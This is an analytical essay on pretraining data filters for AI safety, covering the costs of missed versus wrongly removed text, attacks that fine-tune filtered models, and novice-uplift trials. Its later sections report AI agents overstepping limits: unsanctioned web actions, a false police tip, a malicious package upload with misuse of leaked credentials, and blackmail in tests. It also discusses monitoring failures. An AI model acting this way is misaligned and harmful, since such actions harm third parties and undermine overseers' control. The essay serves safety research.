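A developer may notice a problem with the filter during pretraining. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested how late safety text can be introduced and still help. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. Three models received the rewritten web pages, refusals and warning tags that Maini, Goyal and colleagues had developed, one from the start, one after 20% of pretraining and one after 60%. The two that received this material later trained only on text rated safe until then, and a fourth model trained only on safe text throughout.

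With ordinary text generation, the models that started at 20% or 60% were the safest straight after pretraining, and the one trained only on safe text was the least safe. The pattern was similar after instruction training, which included some safety examples. The differences were clearest after the researchers then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics, when the model that started at 20% stayed the safest.

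But when the software used the warning tags to discard continuations that were turning harmful, starting at the beginning of training worked best on ordinary harmful requests. Sam and colleagues think the model needs long training to connect the tag reliably with harmful text, and they found that the activations of models that started earlier separated safe from harmful text more cleanly. Against prompts optimized by an automated attack, however, the models that started 20% or 60% of the way through did better even with the tags.

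The experiment shows that safety text doesn't need to be there from the first token, which leaves a developer room to add it after finding a fault. It does not test whether a developer can let harmful text through for the first 60% of pretraining and correct the model in the remainder, because the models that started on safety text late had read safe text up to then and had little to repair. For ordinary generation, the finding about timing rests on one pretraining run per starting time, and the spread that the researchers report comes from sampling the same models repeatedly. The late starters also read less safety text in total, although the results did not simply follow the amount.

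### How long the repair lasts

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) found in *Similar Models Learn Differently* that a model trained to refuse harmful requests often stops refusing them after later training unrelated to safety, and that the last text in its pretraining affects how much of this behavior it loses. This suggests that dispositions are not easy to repair permanently.

They took a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model that had trained on 49 billion tokens and made six copies. Each read another 500 million tokens of one kind, such as web pages, mathematics or safety text. All six then got the same instruction training, which taught them to refuse harmful requests, followed by the same preference training for helpfulness. The researchers define erosion as

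erosion = refusal rate after instruction training − refusal rate after preference training.

After instruction training, the copy trained on safety text refused no more often than the copy trained on web pages, and the two scored within about a point of each other on other abilities. A developer who tested them at that stage would have judged them equivalent. Preference training then lowered the refusal rate by 32.2 percentage points for the web copy and 24.0 for the safety copy, averaged over three sets of harmful requests.

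The order of the training text mattered more than exposure to it. A further experiment trained two copies of the model on the same safety text and the same filtered web text, but in opposite orders. The table shows erosion in percentage points on the two sets of requests that barely overlap with the safety text.

| Last text before instruction training | AdvBench | XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 11.7 | 51.9 |
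| Safety text | 8.4 | 35.7 |
| Filtered web pages, then safety text | 2.6 | 34.8 |
| Safety text, then filtered web pages | 12.7 | 50.7 |

Reinforcement learning on arithmetic had the same effect. As the models learned to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, refusal fell by 16.9 points in the web copy and 6.1 points in the safety copy, although both learned the arithmetic equally well. The training did not reward compliance with harmful requests, so the loss of refusal was a side effect, much like the loss of circuit breaking when models were trained on Wikipedia.

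The safety text contained harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and criticism of those drafts. It protected refusals more consistently than a corpus of general writing about AI values, even though that corpus contained more refusal phrases. A crude harm filter might well remove such text from the end of pretraining because of the unsafe drafts. The removal would count as a success when measuring the filter's recall, but it would leave later safety training more fragile.

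It is doubtful that this matters much for large models. When Lu and colleagues added the same 500 million tokens to a model that had already read 504 billion, the protection shrank from 9.1 points to 3.0, with a spread between runs of 4.5. At 4 trillion tokens it was about half a point. The effect seems to depend on the safety text's share of training, and 0.1% to 1% of a modern corpus would be a lot of text. The safety copy refused harmless requests more often too, and a separate classifier showed at most a weak difference in how harmful the two copies' answers were.

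Exposure to bad behaviour in pretraining may leave a different weakness. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) studied emergent misalignment in an artificial language where every question has two sensible answers. They called one aligned and the other misaligned, although neither is harmful. They pretrained small models on different mixtures of the two, then trained them all to give the aligned answer. Finally, they retrained each model on misaligned answers to one kind of task in one subject area.

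On the hardest task, misaligned answers spread further into other subject areas if the model had seen more of them in pretraining. As their share rose from 32.5% to 100%, the increase in misaligned answers in those areas roughly doubled, from about 7% to 15%. On the easiest task, the increase stayed between 15% and 18%. Alignment training after pretraining had evidently not erased the effect of this exposure, at least for tasks the model had learned poorly.

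A harm filter would leave far less misaligned text than these mixtures contained, since even the lowest had nearly a third misaligned answers. If the effect on the hardest task were linear, one percentage point less bad text would reduce the later spread by about a tenth of a point. The experiment shows that misaligned text can have a lasting effect, but it gives little reason to think that a few missed documents would have a noticeable one.

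The same researchers also found that misalignment is easy to reverse. They fine-tuned ordinary assistant models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on bad answers to one kind of task in one subject area, such as medical advice, and then on good answers. Almost any set of good answers brought misaligned behaviour close to zero, even one from a different subject and a different kind of task. Training on the outputs of an aligned model also worked. A developer could therefore repair the model without knowing which documents had corrupted it. This is a big advantage over unlearning, where the forget set has to cover the subject.

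This seems to conflict with the results of Tice and colleagues, whose safety training did not carry over well from misuse to deception. The results probably differ because Askin and colleagues started with models that already had extensive safety training. Their good answers may have brought back a disposition that those models still had, while the models in the other study had never acquired it. If so, the easy repairs apply to damage done after safety training, whereas the documents that a pretraining filter misses do their damage before safety training begins.

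### Catching bad behaviour from outside

Blocking works better for some dispositions than for others. A classifier can recognize an insult or an answer to a harmful request from the text alone, but deception is much harder to recognize because a deceptive answer may look ordinary. The definition of misalignment that thezvi quotes from Anthropic's report explicitly covers cases where the output looks harmless.

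Anthropic argues that its models pose a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, partly because they are bad at covert action, so monitoring would catch them. The company concedes that many of its other claims depend on this one. thezvi thinks the claim is probably true for now but doubts that the company would notice trouble. According to thezvi, models in one evaluation had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents, and Anthropic found out only through a later review. Blocking deception and power-seeking therefore has the same weakness that the contractor incident exposed in the biology classifiers, and it is also hard to know what to look for.

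### Open-weight and closed models

The developer of an open-weight model has to make every correction before release, because it can't recall the copies people have downloaded. Blocking won't work, since anyone who runs the model can leave the classifier out. Suppression of hazardous knowledge fails under ordinary fine-tuning. A missed document that taught the model something dangerous therefore can't be corrected in practice, and the developer should count the full harm of such a miss in the threshold rule.

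In open-weight models, misses that affect dispositions are easier to correct, but only for people who want a well-behaved model. They can repeat safety training if fine-tuning has weakened it, and a few thousand good examples may be enough. A malicious user can remove the safety training, whatever the filter caught. Misses of this kind help that user little, because bad behaviour is easy to teach, whereas missed knowledge can spare an attacker the work of finding and assembling specialist text.

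For closed models, the order partly reverses. Hazardous knowledge is still hard to erase, but the developer controls all further training, so it can apply circuit breaking last and repeat it whenever the model changes. It can also use a classifier to block requests by subject, which is a fairly well-defined task, and improve the classifier later. Toxic speech and compliance with harmful requests are at least as easy to correct in this way. Deception and power-seeking are harder to correct because, although post-training may reduce them, the developer has no equivalent of a biology test to confirm that it worked and no reliable classifier to catch what remains. If missed stories about AI turn out to shape such behaviour, they could be harder to correct than a missed virology paper.

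## Whether wrongly removed text can be restored

Text that a filter wrongly removed is easier to find than harmful text it missed, because the developer still has the removed documents. The developer can read a sample of them, run a better classifier over the rest, and train the model on whatever should have been kept. If this takes little time and compute, wrongly removing text is a mild error, and the developer can reasonably filter heavily.

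Filters for hazardous knowledge involve a trade-off between making wrongly removed knowledge easy to restore and making the model hard to tamper with. A filtered model that learns ordinary virology from a little extra text will probably learn dangerous virology that way too, and anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can train it.

The developer and the outsider do face different bills, though. Restoring a subject costs roughly

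cost of obtaining the text + cost of the computing.

Because the developer kept the removed text, it pays only for the computing, while an outsider may have to pay for both the text and the computing. A filter can therefore be cheap to repair but expensive to defeat when the dangerous text is hard to get. If that text is public, the outsider pays nearly the same as the developer.

### How much training it takes

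O'Brien and colleagues attacked their filtered models by training them on scientific papers about WMDP's biology topics. Each attack made two passes through the papers, totaling 305 million tokens and about 10,000 steps. The models resisted the attacks throughout, far longer than models with post-training safeguards did. But the researchers say this is not much training in absolute terms, and that an attacker who can run 100 steps almost certainly has the computers, code and skill to run thousands more.

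*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, written in part by several researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, estimates that reversing the safeguard with that attack would cost less than $100 in computing if the attacker already had a suitable dataset. It assumes that an attacker would need at most 10,000 steps, and that the 17 hours O'Brien and colleagues report, on two chips, covered all four of their attack runs. If each run took 17 hours, the cost would be about $170, which is still low.

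The same researchers measured recovery in protein language models, which learn to predict amino acids in a protein much as a text model predicts words. They trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins. Then they trained the filtered models on the missing proteins until each matched an unfiltered model of the same size. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on one H100 chip and cost $47 to $79. No model needed more than 1.4 billion tokens to recover.

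The computation needed for recovery rose steeply with model size, from at most 0.44 exaFLOPs at 150 million parameters to between 14 and 24 at 3 billion (an exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations). The researchers think this could become an obstacle for much larger models. At 650 million parameters, recovery closed a gap in loss of 0.36 to 0.44 on viral proteins but slightly raised the loss on other proteins, by 0.01 to 0.03. A developer who restored the same data in the same way would also see this increase.

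Recovery was far quicker in *DETER*. After document filtering alone, a model with a billion parameters needed 100,000 tokens of medical papers, about the length of a novel, to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. The researchers then combined filtering with suppression. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the model took one step that made it worse at predicting highly medical documents from the removed text. With suppression, it needed 2.09 million tokens to recover. The increase grew with model size, from 3-fold in the smallest model to 20-fold in the largest.

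Even twenty times as much training takes little compute. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training on 2.09 million tokens would take an H100 about 40 seconds at the speed the protein researchers assumed.

Suppression also makes over-removals worse, because the model loses a harmless document that the classifier wrongly selected and then trains against its content. In the largest models, the loss on correct answers to biology questions rose by 0.59 with suppression and by 0.44 with filtering alone. The main results include how fast models relearn medicine with further training, but not how fast they relearn biology, which is what a developer would want to restore.

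Further training restored missing knowledge in genome models better when the new data closely resembled what had been left out. The developers of Evo 2 excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells from its training data. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) trained the model on some of these viruses and tested it on a related species it had not seen. Within 50 training steps, it predicted that species' sequences about as well as harmless ones from its original training data. The model improved much less on viruses from a different genus, the next level up in biological classification. In one virus family, 1,000 steps lowered its uncertainty by only about 20%, and in another, 2,000 steps made no significant difference.

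The table uses the protein researchers' price of $4 per H100-hour to estimate the costs for the medical and genome models.

| Filtered model | What counts as recovery | Extra training | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, 6.9 billion parameters (O'Brien and colleagues) | Answering biology questions | Up to 305 million tokens | Under $100 |
| Text, 1 billion (*DETER*), filtering only | Predicting medical papers | 0.10 million tokens | Under 1 cent |
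| The same, with suppression | Predicting medical papers | 2.09 million tokens | About 4 cents |
| Proteins, 3 billion | Predicting viral proteins | Up to 1.4 billion tokens | $47–79 |
| Genomes, 7 billion (Wei and colleagues) | Predicting a related virus species | 50 steps | About $3 |

### Why the figures differ so much

The protein filter looks the most durable of all when measured in tokens, but the researchers who tested it call it "not durable" because they judge it by money and access to data, and most protein sequences are in public databases. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* similarly concludes that filtering biological models with public data and open weights slows or deters attackers but doesn't stop them. It also lists language models as a way to remove such safeguards, so attackers' lack of technical skill may offer less protection than it used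 to.

For text models, O'Brien and colleagues expect data to be the bottleneck. Based on the cost of making WMDP, they suggest that a good set of attack documents could cost tens of thousands of dollars and take a lot of expert time. Dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble than the harmless substitute they used. If they are right, the computing bill of under $100 is a small part of the total. But they acknowledge that it is poorly understood how much the attack's success depends on the effort put into the dataset, and a small, rough collection might be enough.

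The choice of test explains much of the gap between 0.10 million tokens and 305 million. The unfiltered model in *DETER* had trained on educational web pages, so it was probably not well adapted to the format of medical papers either. A filtered model can therefore catch up with it by learning the papers' style before learning much medicine. The suppressed model's results fit this explanation, because it was still worse than the merely filtered model at predicting correct answers to medical questions long after it had caught up on medical papers.

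*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* guards against this problem by including ordinary scientific papers in every model's training data, in the same format as the papers on the removed subjects. The researchers attacked filtered models with about 0.5 million tokens, five times what was enough in the medical experiment. The attack recovered less of the missing ability in larger models, up to 5 billion parameters. That budget represents an attacker with limited resources, and the researchers expect that more data or computing would restore at least part of the ability.

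Studies also disagree about how model size affects recovery. Rathi and Radford found that larger filtered models needed a smaller share of their pretraining tokens to recover, while the protein researchers found that they needed a larger share. Some of the disagreement arises because Rathi and Radford gave larger models more pretraining text, so the same number of recovery tokens was a smaller share of it. Protein models of every size trained on about 315 billion tokens. In *DETER*, the number of tokens needed after filtering hardly changed, at 0.13 million for the smallest model and 0.10 million for the largest.

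A more basic problem is that it is unclear what the number of steps measures. Two models can give identical answers but have different parameters, and the same further training can then change one faster than the other. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* tested this on O'Brien and colleagues' models, using attacks of about 300 steps. After a change to its parameters that took little compute and left its answers the same, the filtered model learned the attack data about as well as the unfiltered one. Another such change made the unfiltered model slower to learn than the filtered one. The researchers conclude that filtering by itself may provide little or no tamper resistance.

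That conclusion goes beyond what the experiment showed. The attacks were about a thirtieth as long as the original ones, with three runs of each. The rewritten filtered model still scored somewhat lower than the unfiltered one on questions held back from training. The researchers also sped up only the filtered model before comparing the two, although an attacker might be able to speed up either. Still, testing only one version of the parameters isn't enough for a developer to promise that a filter will withstand a given number of steps.

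### When the developer does the restoring

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* also provides the closest test of how a developer might restore removed material. The researchers trained models of 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of general text that excluded four specialist subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. They then made a copy for each subject and trained it on about 40 million tokens of the missing material, mixed with general text to preserve its existing abilities. Each copy became roughly as good at its subject as a model trained on the same material during pretraining, and it maintained its general performance.

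So a developer can restore a whole subject late, at least as measured by loss in fairly small models. The developer used 40 million tokens, about 80 times as many as the attacker had in the same study. The repair and the attack differed only in the data available, so an outsider who had those 40 million tokens could run the same training and should get the same result.

This makes the conflict milder for most wrongly removed text. The basketball article and the oil-price story that O'Brien and colleagues' filter removed are public and harmless, so the developer or anyone else can restore them without helping an attacker. The conflict is greatest for text that is both useful and dangerous, such as a published paper on how a virus spreads. Restoring it gives a vaccine researcher and an attacker the same facts. If the developer leaves it out, either can still download the paper and train an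 open-weight model on it.

Restoring harmless text could also make the dangerous material that stays filtered out easier to learn. Protein models provide some evidence for this. When the protein researchers trained a filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins alone, it got better at predicting the effects of mutations in viral ones. Its average correlation with the measured effects rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of its original gap to the unfiltered model. On a further set of viral tests unrelated to the training proteins, the same training closed 33% of the gap. Training on Wikipedia produced no similar improvement in O'Brien and colleagues' filtered text models, but few Wikipedia articles are close to weapons-relevant biology. None of these experiments attacked a filtered text model after restoring its wrongly removed biology, which is the test a developer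 of an open-weight model would need.

Many developers may not need to restore anything. O'Brien and colleagues note that their models kept most of their performance even though the filter removed a lot of harmless text, and they expect better filters to remove far less. A developer who does restore text should probably do so before post-training, because Lu and colleagues found that training a model afterward can weaken its refusals.

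### Supplying the facts when they are needed

O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could answer questions about biology papers when given the abstracts, because a model does not have to remember a fact to use it. The researchers asked a language model to write questions that an expert could answer from memory, a non-expert would find hard, and anyone could answer from the abstract.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could connect its model to a database of dual-use knowledge, meaning knowledge with both good and harmful uses, only when serving trusted users. The company could add a wrongly removed paper to the database the same day and withdraw it just as quickly. This is the cheapest repair for a developer because nothing has to be retrained.

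The test is limited evidence because its questions were meant to be trivial for anyone who had the abstract. A model that can find an answer in a paragraph may still be unable to judge whether an experiment is sound or to combine results from twenty papers. Those tasks require background knowledge of the field, which a heavy filter may also have removed. A database therefore seems a good way to supply missing facts, but it is doubtful that it can make up for missing background knowledge.

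An attacker with an open-weight model can make the same repair by pasting in a paper or giving the model a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a search can find the dangerous information, the attacker could find it without the model, so the model adds little. This is persuasive for a single fact in an abstract, but less so for technical material that an untrained person could find and not understand, since the model could be a real help in explaining it.

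Circuit breaking, which stops a model from using such information even when it is in the prompt, would also block the repair. A company that wanted both the protection and the repair could leave circuit breaking off for trusted users. O'Brien and colleagues apply it through small add-on matrices, so this should be simple on the company's own servers. The developer of an open-weight model can't limit the exception to trusted users, because anyone who downloads the model can remove the matrices.

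### Separate versions for trusted users

Rathi and Radford propose giving the public a filtered model and trusted users a fully capable one. They argue that the developer would not have to train the fully capable model from scratch, because adding the dual-use text back would be reasonably efficient for a developer, though still quite expensive for an adversary. If the model is closed, the developer can make restoration easy with little risk of helping adversaries, because outsiders can't train the model unless they steal it.

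Filtering separately for five combinations of subjects, as *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* did for comparison, takes five full training runs. A company could instead copy one model and train each copy on its missing subject, but it would then have to keep a whole model running for each, even if few people used it. Small add-ons for a shared model are cheaper, and the study tested two kinds. Add-ons trained after pretraining worked well one at a time but generally got worse when combined. Modules trained during pretraining could be combined freely, and turning one up from zero to full strength gradually restored its subject without changing general performance.

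With an arrangement like this, the effect of over-removal depends on who gets access. A virologist approved by the company loses little, while a student or small laboratory without approval still has the weaker model. The protection also depends on the company's checks, and the contractor incident at Anthropic shows that such checks can fail for months. A developer releasing open weights could delete the sensitive modules first, but the public could then recover the useful part only by training.

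### Text that disposition filters remove

Filters for toxic or misaligned text carry different risks. They can weaken a model's ability to recognize bad conduct. Longpre and colleagues measured a small loss of this ability, which persisted after training on labelled examples. The filters can also remove ordinary speech that a classifier mistakes for abuse, such as text in a dialect that was rare in its training data, a slur that members of a group use among themselves, or a victim's account of what an abuser said.

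Researchers in this field have long worried about whose text is filtered out. They usually cite *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu and colleagues, 2021) and *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge and colleagues, 2021). O'Brien and colleagues cite both for cultural biases in content moderation. Rathi and Radford cite Dodge and colleagues for a related problem, the loss of harmless documents that contain a few unwanted words.

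This kind of bias makes over-removal more harmful than one would expect from the number of documents removed. If the removed pages made up much of the text in one dialect, the model might understand that dialect's speakers poorly, and its average score on general tests would probably not show the problem.

Restoring text that the classifier mistook for abuse barely conflicts with tamper resistance. A page of dialect or a survivor's memoir gives nothing useful to an attacker, who needs only a few examples to make a model abusive anyway. Finding this text is harder, because the classifier that misjudged it can't be trusted to identify it among everything removed. The developer needs readers who know the dialect or the subject, and they can check only a sample.

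Whether adding the text late would help a model is less certain. The best evidence comes from Tice and colleagues, who varied when they added documents about well-behaved AIs. One model was trained on about 500 million tokens of them during midtraining only. Another was trained on the same amount after midtraining, mixed with an equal amount of repeated midtraining text. A third was trained on such documents throughout, about eleven times as many in total. After identical post-training, the model given the documents after midtraining chose the misaligned action in 15.2% of scenarios, compared with 13.2% for the model given them throughout.

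Adding the good examples late also reduced general ability slightly less than including them throughout. Both late versions averaged 47% on seven general tests, compared with 45% for the model given good examples throughout and 49% for the model given none. These models were all unfiltered, but filtering does not seem to stop a model from learning from such documents, since a filtered model given them performed about as well as an unfiltered one. If a filter leaves a model with a poor idea of how an AI should behave, the developer can therefore probably correct much of the problem without restarting training.

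However, this replaces the removed text rather than restoring it. Tice and colleagues added new documents, each written to show an AI making a good choice. The text their filter had removed was a mixture of news, research, fiction and complaint, much of it unflattering to AI. They found that documents about badly behaved AIs had a larger effect when they came late in training, so a model that was given all the removed text, unsorted, only at the end might behave worse than one trained on it from the start.

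Neither they nor Longpre and colleagues trained a filtered model on the text that its filter had removed, so it is unknown how much of that text a model would need to understand a dialect or recognize abuse as well as an unfiltered model does. Researchers could test this with fairly little compute by training a toxicity-filtered model on the harmless part of the removed text and comparing it with a model that had those documents in its training data throughout. Vocabulary and usage would probably return quickly, since models pick up the style of a new kind of text early in training. Recognition of abuse might return more slowly and could require some of the abusive text as well.

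## How much harm a miss can do

A document that slips past a filter does harm only if it changes what the model can or will do, and that change then leads to damage in the world. The expected harm is roughly

P(the text changes the model) × P(the change leads to harm) × size of the harm,

where P means probability. Because the factors multiply, a harm a million times larger counts no more than a small one if it is also a million times less likely.

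Filtering experiments measure only the chance that missed text changes the model. Whether the change leads to harm depends partly on the developer's other safeguards. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* lists five safeguards: pretraining filters, post-training, monitoring, access control and pre-release evaluations. Knowledge from a missed virology paper usually has to get past several of these before it can help an attacker. Nobody can measure the size of the harm for disasters that have never happened.

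### The case that missed knowledge is worse

Someone who releases a contagious pathogen can't control how many people it infects. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report on misuse of its Claude models, discusses highly pathogenic bird flu, which kills roughly half of the people with confirmed infections. The virus does not yet spread efficiently between people, but a version that did could kill millions.

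Building a weapon takes materials and skill as well as knowledge, though. An attacker has to obtain a virus or the means to make one, keep cells alive, notice when an experiment has gone wrong, and then produce and release enough of the virus. Text from a model helps with only some of these steps.

The argument also holds that one success is enough. If n attackers try independently, and each has a probability q of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is

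1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

With q at one in a thousand, that is about 1% for ten attackers and 63% for a thousand. So even if a model fails to help nearly everyone who asks, the developer can't be very reassured. But a missed document raises q only if it supplies a step that the attacker could not otherwise complete, and a single document rarely does. An attacker who is stuck on two steps gains nothing from solving one of them, and a model often has to train on several documents before it learns a fact. The number of people seriously trying to build such a weapon is also probably much closer to ten than to a thousand.

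Finally, an attacker who wants to make a virus more transmissible can ask the model in fifty different ways and keep the most useful answer. The danger therefore depends on the model's best answer, which a few missed papers on the right subject might improve. But someone that determined would also search the web and the journals, so if the missed text is public, the model may only have saved the attacker a search.

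### What trials with novices found

Two controlled studies from 2026 tested how much AI helps people with little or no experience of biological experiments, one in a laboratory and the other at a computer.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 novices, half of them from biological fields, had eight weeks in a real laboratory. A randomly chosen half could use the internet and leading mid-2025 models with their safety classifiers switched off. The other half had only the internet. Nobody taught either group the techniques, and participants had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main goal was to complete three tasks that resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

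Only 5.2% of the group with AI completed all three tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group without it. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. AI seemed to help with parts of the work. In the group with AI, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the other group, and the AI group got further in nearly every procedure. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

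So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It is good evidence only against a huge effect, since it could easily have missed a moderate one. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading about it. A few more virology papers in the training data would not have changed that. The laboratory also supplied the equipment and materials, which a real attacker would have to find.

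AI made a much bigger difference on paper-and-computer tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets, with up to 13 hours allowed for some. Access to AI raised accuracy from about 5% to about 17%. On a test of practical virology, novices scored 28% with AI and 5% without it. Experts with only the internet scored 22%, although they had at most half an hour per question.

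These results weaken the objection that dangerous text is already easy to find by searching. The novices without AI could search as much as they liked and still got nearly everything wrong, presumably because they didn't know what to look for or couldn't understand what they found.

The one exception was a virus design task for which the researchers gave every participant the key paper. Novices with AI scored 53% on it and those without scored 58%, which is no real difference. Perhaps much of AI's value on the other tasks came from knowing or finding the right material, and a knowledge filter could remove some of that value. But this task was the messiest part of the study, because the models did not have the paper and sometimes refused to answer, and the researchers had accidentally left out part of the participants' instructions.

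Neither study compared a filtered model with an unfiltered one. Taking away AI altogether should matter more than taking away some of its knowledge, so the results are closer to an upper limit on how much a filter could have hindered novices in 2025. Even a perfect filter would have left some of the help in place, because at least one of the tools Zhang and colleagues provided could search the web.

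Both studies also tested older models. One of the laboratory trial's senior authors, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, warns that the trial covered only one threat, a novice doing laboratory work. AI might help more in the real world, because many participants may have been slow to learn to use it and other companies may build better tools around the same models.

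### Scientists who already have a laboratory

Materials and skill are much less of an obstacle for a trained scientist. Anthropic describes five cases in which working scientists used Claude for research that could also have aided weapons development. It does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm.

| Research | What Claude did | What the biology classifier did |
|---|---|---|
| Making chikungunya virus spread better and evade immunity | Edited later research documents | Blocked the original grant application |
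| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Analysed data and helped plan experiments | Confined the work to the weakest models |
| How relatives of smallpox evade the immune system | Drafted a whole grant application in about an hour | Did not block it |
| Venom peptides | Helped build an atlas and a system for designing new ones | Mostly let it through |
| Redesigned toxins | Helped with the research and co-wrote progress reports | Mostly let it through |

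Claude did useful work in most of these cases before Anthropic banned the accounts, so ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) is only partly right to present them as efforts that the company stopped.

The chikungunya case supports the premise that determined users look for the most helpful answers. The researchers reached Claude through another developer's platform, and that developer had programmed it to use more permissive models for requests that Claude would refuse. But the availability of such models also weakens the case for strict filtering by any one company, because a document that its filter misses adds little if a competitor's model offers the same help. A missed document adds most when that company's model is the most capable one the user can reach.

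It is also unclear how much of this help depended on hazardous documents. In the case of the smallpox relatives, Claude supplied the central hypothesis, the experimental design, the dosing and the statistical plan. That takes broad knowledge of virology and of how scientists write grant applications, much of which a model would still learn if a filter removed weapons-relevant papers. In the bird flu case, Anthropic judged the help mainly clerical, though the models were old.

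No one is known to have traced Claude's help in any of the five cases to particular pretraining documents, but the cases do give a better idea of who might benefit from a miss. A scientist with a high-containment laboratory may lack only one or two facts, so a paper that gets past the filter could be far more likely to supply what that scientist lacks than what a novice lacks.

Some of those scientists may work for governments. Anthropic cites the US intelligence agencies' 2026 assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. GovAI points out that AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, let experts test many more designs than before, and that developers may eventually automate the laboratory work too. Anthropic believes its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could help a sophisticated user with dangerous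 biology, but it does not give that assurance for its current models.

### The case that a bad disposition is worse

A harmful disposition is present in every conversation and can do harm without a malicious user, whereas a fact about a virus does harm only when someone uses it. The formula for repeated attempts also applies here, but n is the number of tasks, which is far larger. If a model has a one-in-a-million chance of doing something seriously harmful in each task, the chance that it does so at least once in a million tasks is 63%. Popular models handle many more tasks than that. The formula assumes that failures are independent, but copies of one model share its flaws and may fail together in the same situation.

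Anthropic uses the term "agentic misalignment" for a model pursuing its own motivation against a user's instructions, for instance by protecting another model or steering a human colleague. In Anthropic's earlier tests, leading models took harmful actions in invented scenarios about blackmail, corporate espionage and murder.

Anthropic has since described four kinds of unwanted actions on real websites in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its own web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies.

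In the best-known case, described in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On July 18, the model reached a page about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia and used a tip form to send the police a made-up sighting of someone "matching the description", although the page contained no description. The instructions forbade logging in, entering personal data and making purchases, but not submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The tip ended up as spam, and the police did not investigate it.

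Nobody involved wanted to mislead the police, so the case supports the claim that a model can misbehave without a malicious user. The damage was slight, and Anthropic judged that all the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact.

Some incidents during security tests were more serious. Anthropic reported in September that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software, after testers had wrongly told it that it had no internet access. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the same model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs in separate tests by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately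 enabled internet access.

In principle, an agent this reckless could do catastrophic damage before anyone stopped it if it had access to a bank's payment systems or an automated biology laboratory. It would be even more dangerous if it also had hazardous knowledge, and misses by both kinds of filter would then contribute to the same disaster.

The incidents support only part of that argument. The testers had asked for a cyberattack, although on a fictional target, and had turned off the usual safeguards. Anthropic found that the models in its four incidents never pursued goals beyond the assigned task or tried to hide what they had done. Their behavior was reckless, and recklessness can be very destructive, but it is quite different from seeking power. Training may also reduce it. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and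 two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

The evidence that pretraining text caused the bad behaviour is weaker than the evidence that the behaviour occurred. No one is known to have traced the October website actions to pretraining documents. In the hacking incidents, Mythos 5 tended to explain away signs that its targets were real. Anthropic searched the model's training for the source of this habit and found no single cause. Adding more alignment exercises to later training made the habit less common.

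Blackmail is the exception. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic believes Claude's blackmail in tests originally came from internet text portraying AI as evil and keen to preserve itself. If that is right, stories that a filter misses can affect behavior that matters. But Anthropic also says newer models no longer behave this way, so the harm was at least partly correctable. And a few extra stories seem unlikely to change a model, given how little changed when Tice and colleagues added millions of documents about badly behaved AIs throughout training.

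### Toxic speech

A single instance of toxic speech usually does limited harm. Someone insulted by a chatbot can close the window and complain. A cruel reply to a person in crisis is worse, and a model that demeans one group in millions of conversations may do damage that isn't visible in any single reply. Even so, the total harm grows roughly with the number of bad replies, and there is no obvious way for one of them to kill a million people.

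Treating all dispositions alike would therefore be a mistake. The worst outcomes of deception and power-seeking are closer in size to those of weapons knowledge than to those of abuse, even though a developer might use one classifier for abuse and deception and another for biology.

### Average harm and worst-case harm

The invented figures below show how the ranking can depend on what a developer wants to minimize. Each row is a batch of missed documents, with harm in arbitrary units.

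| Missed text | Chance it changes the model | Chance the change leads to harm | Size of harm | Average harm | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology papers | 1% | 0.01% | 1,000,000,000 | 1,000 | 1 in a million |
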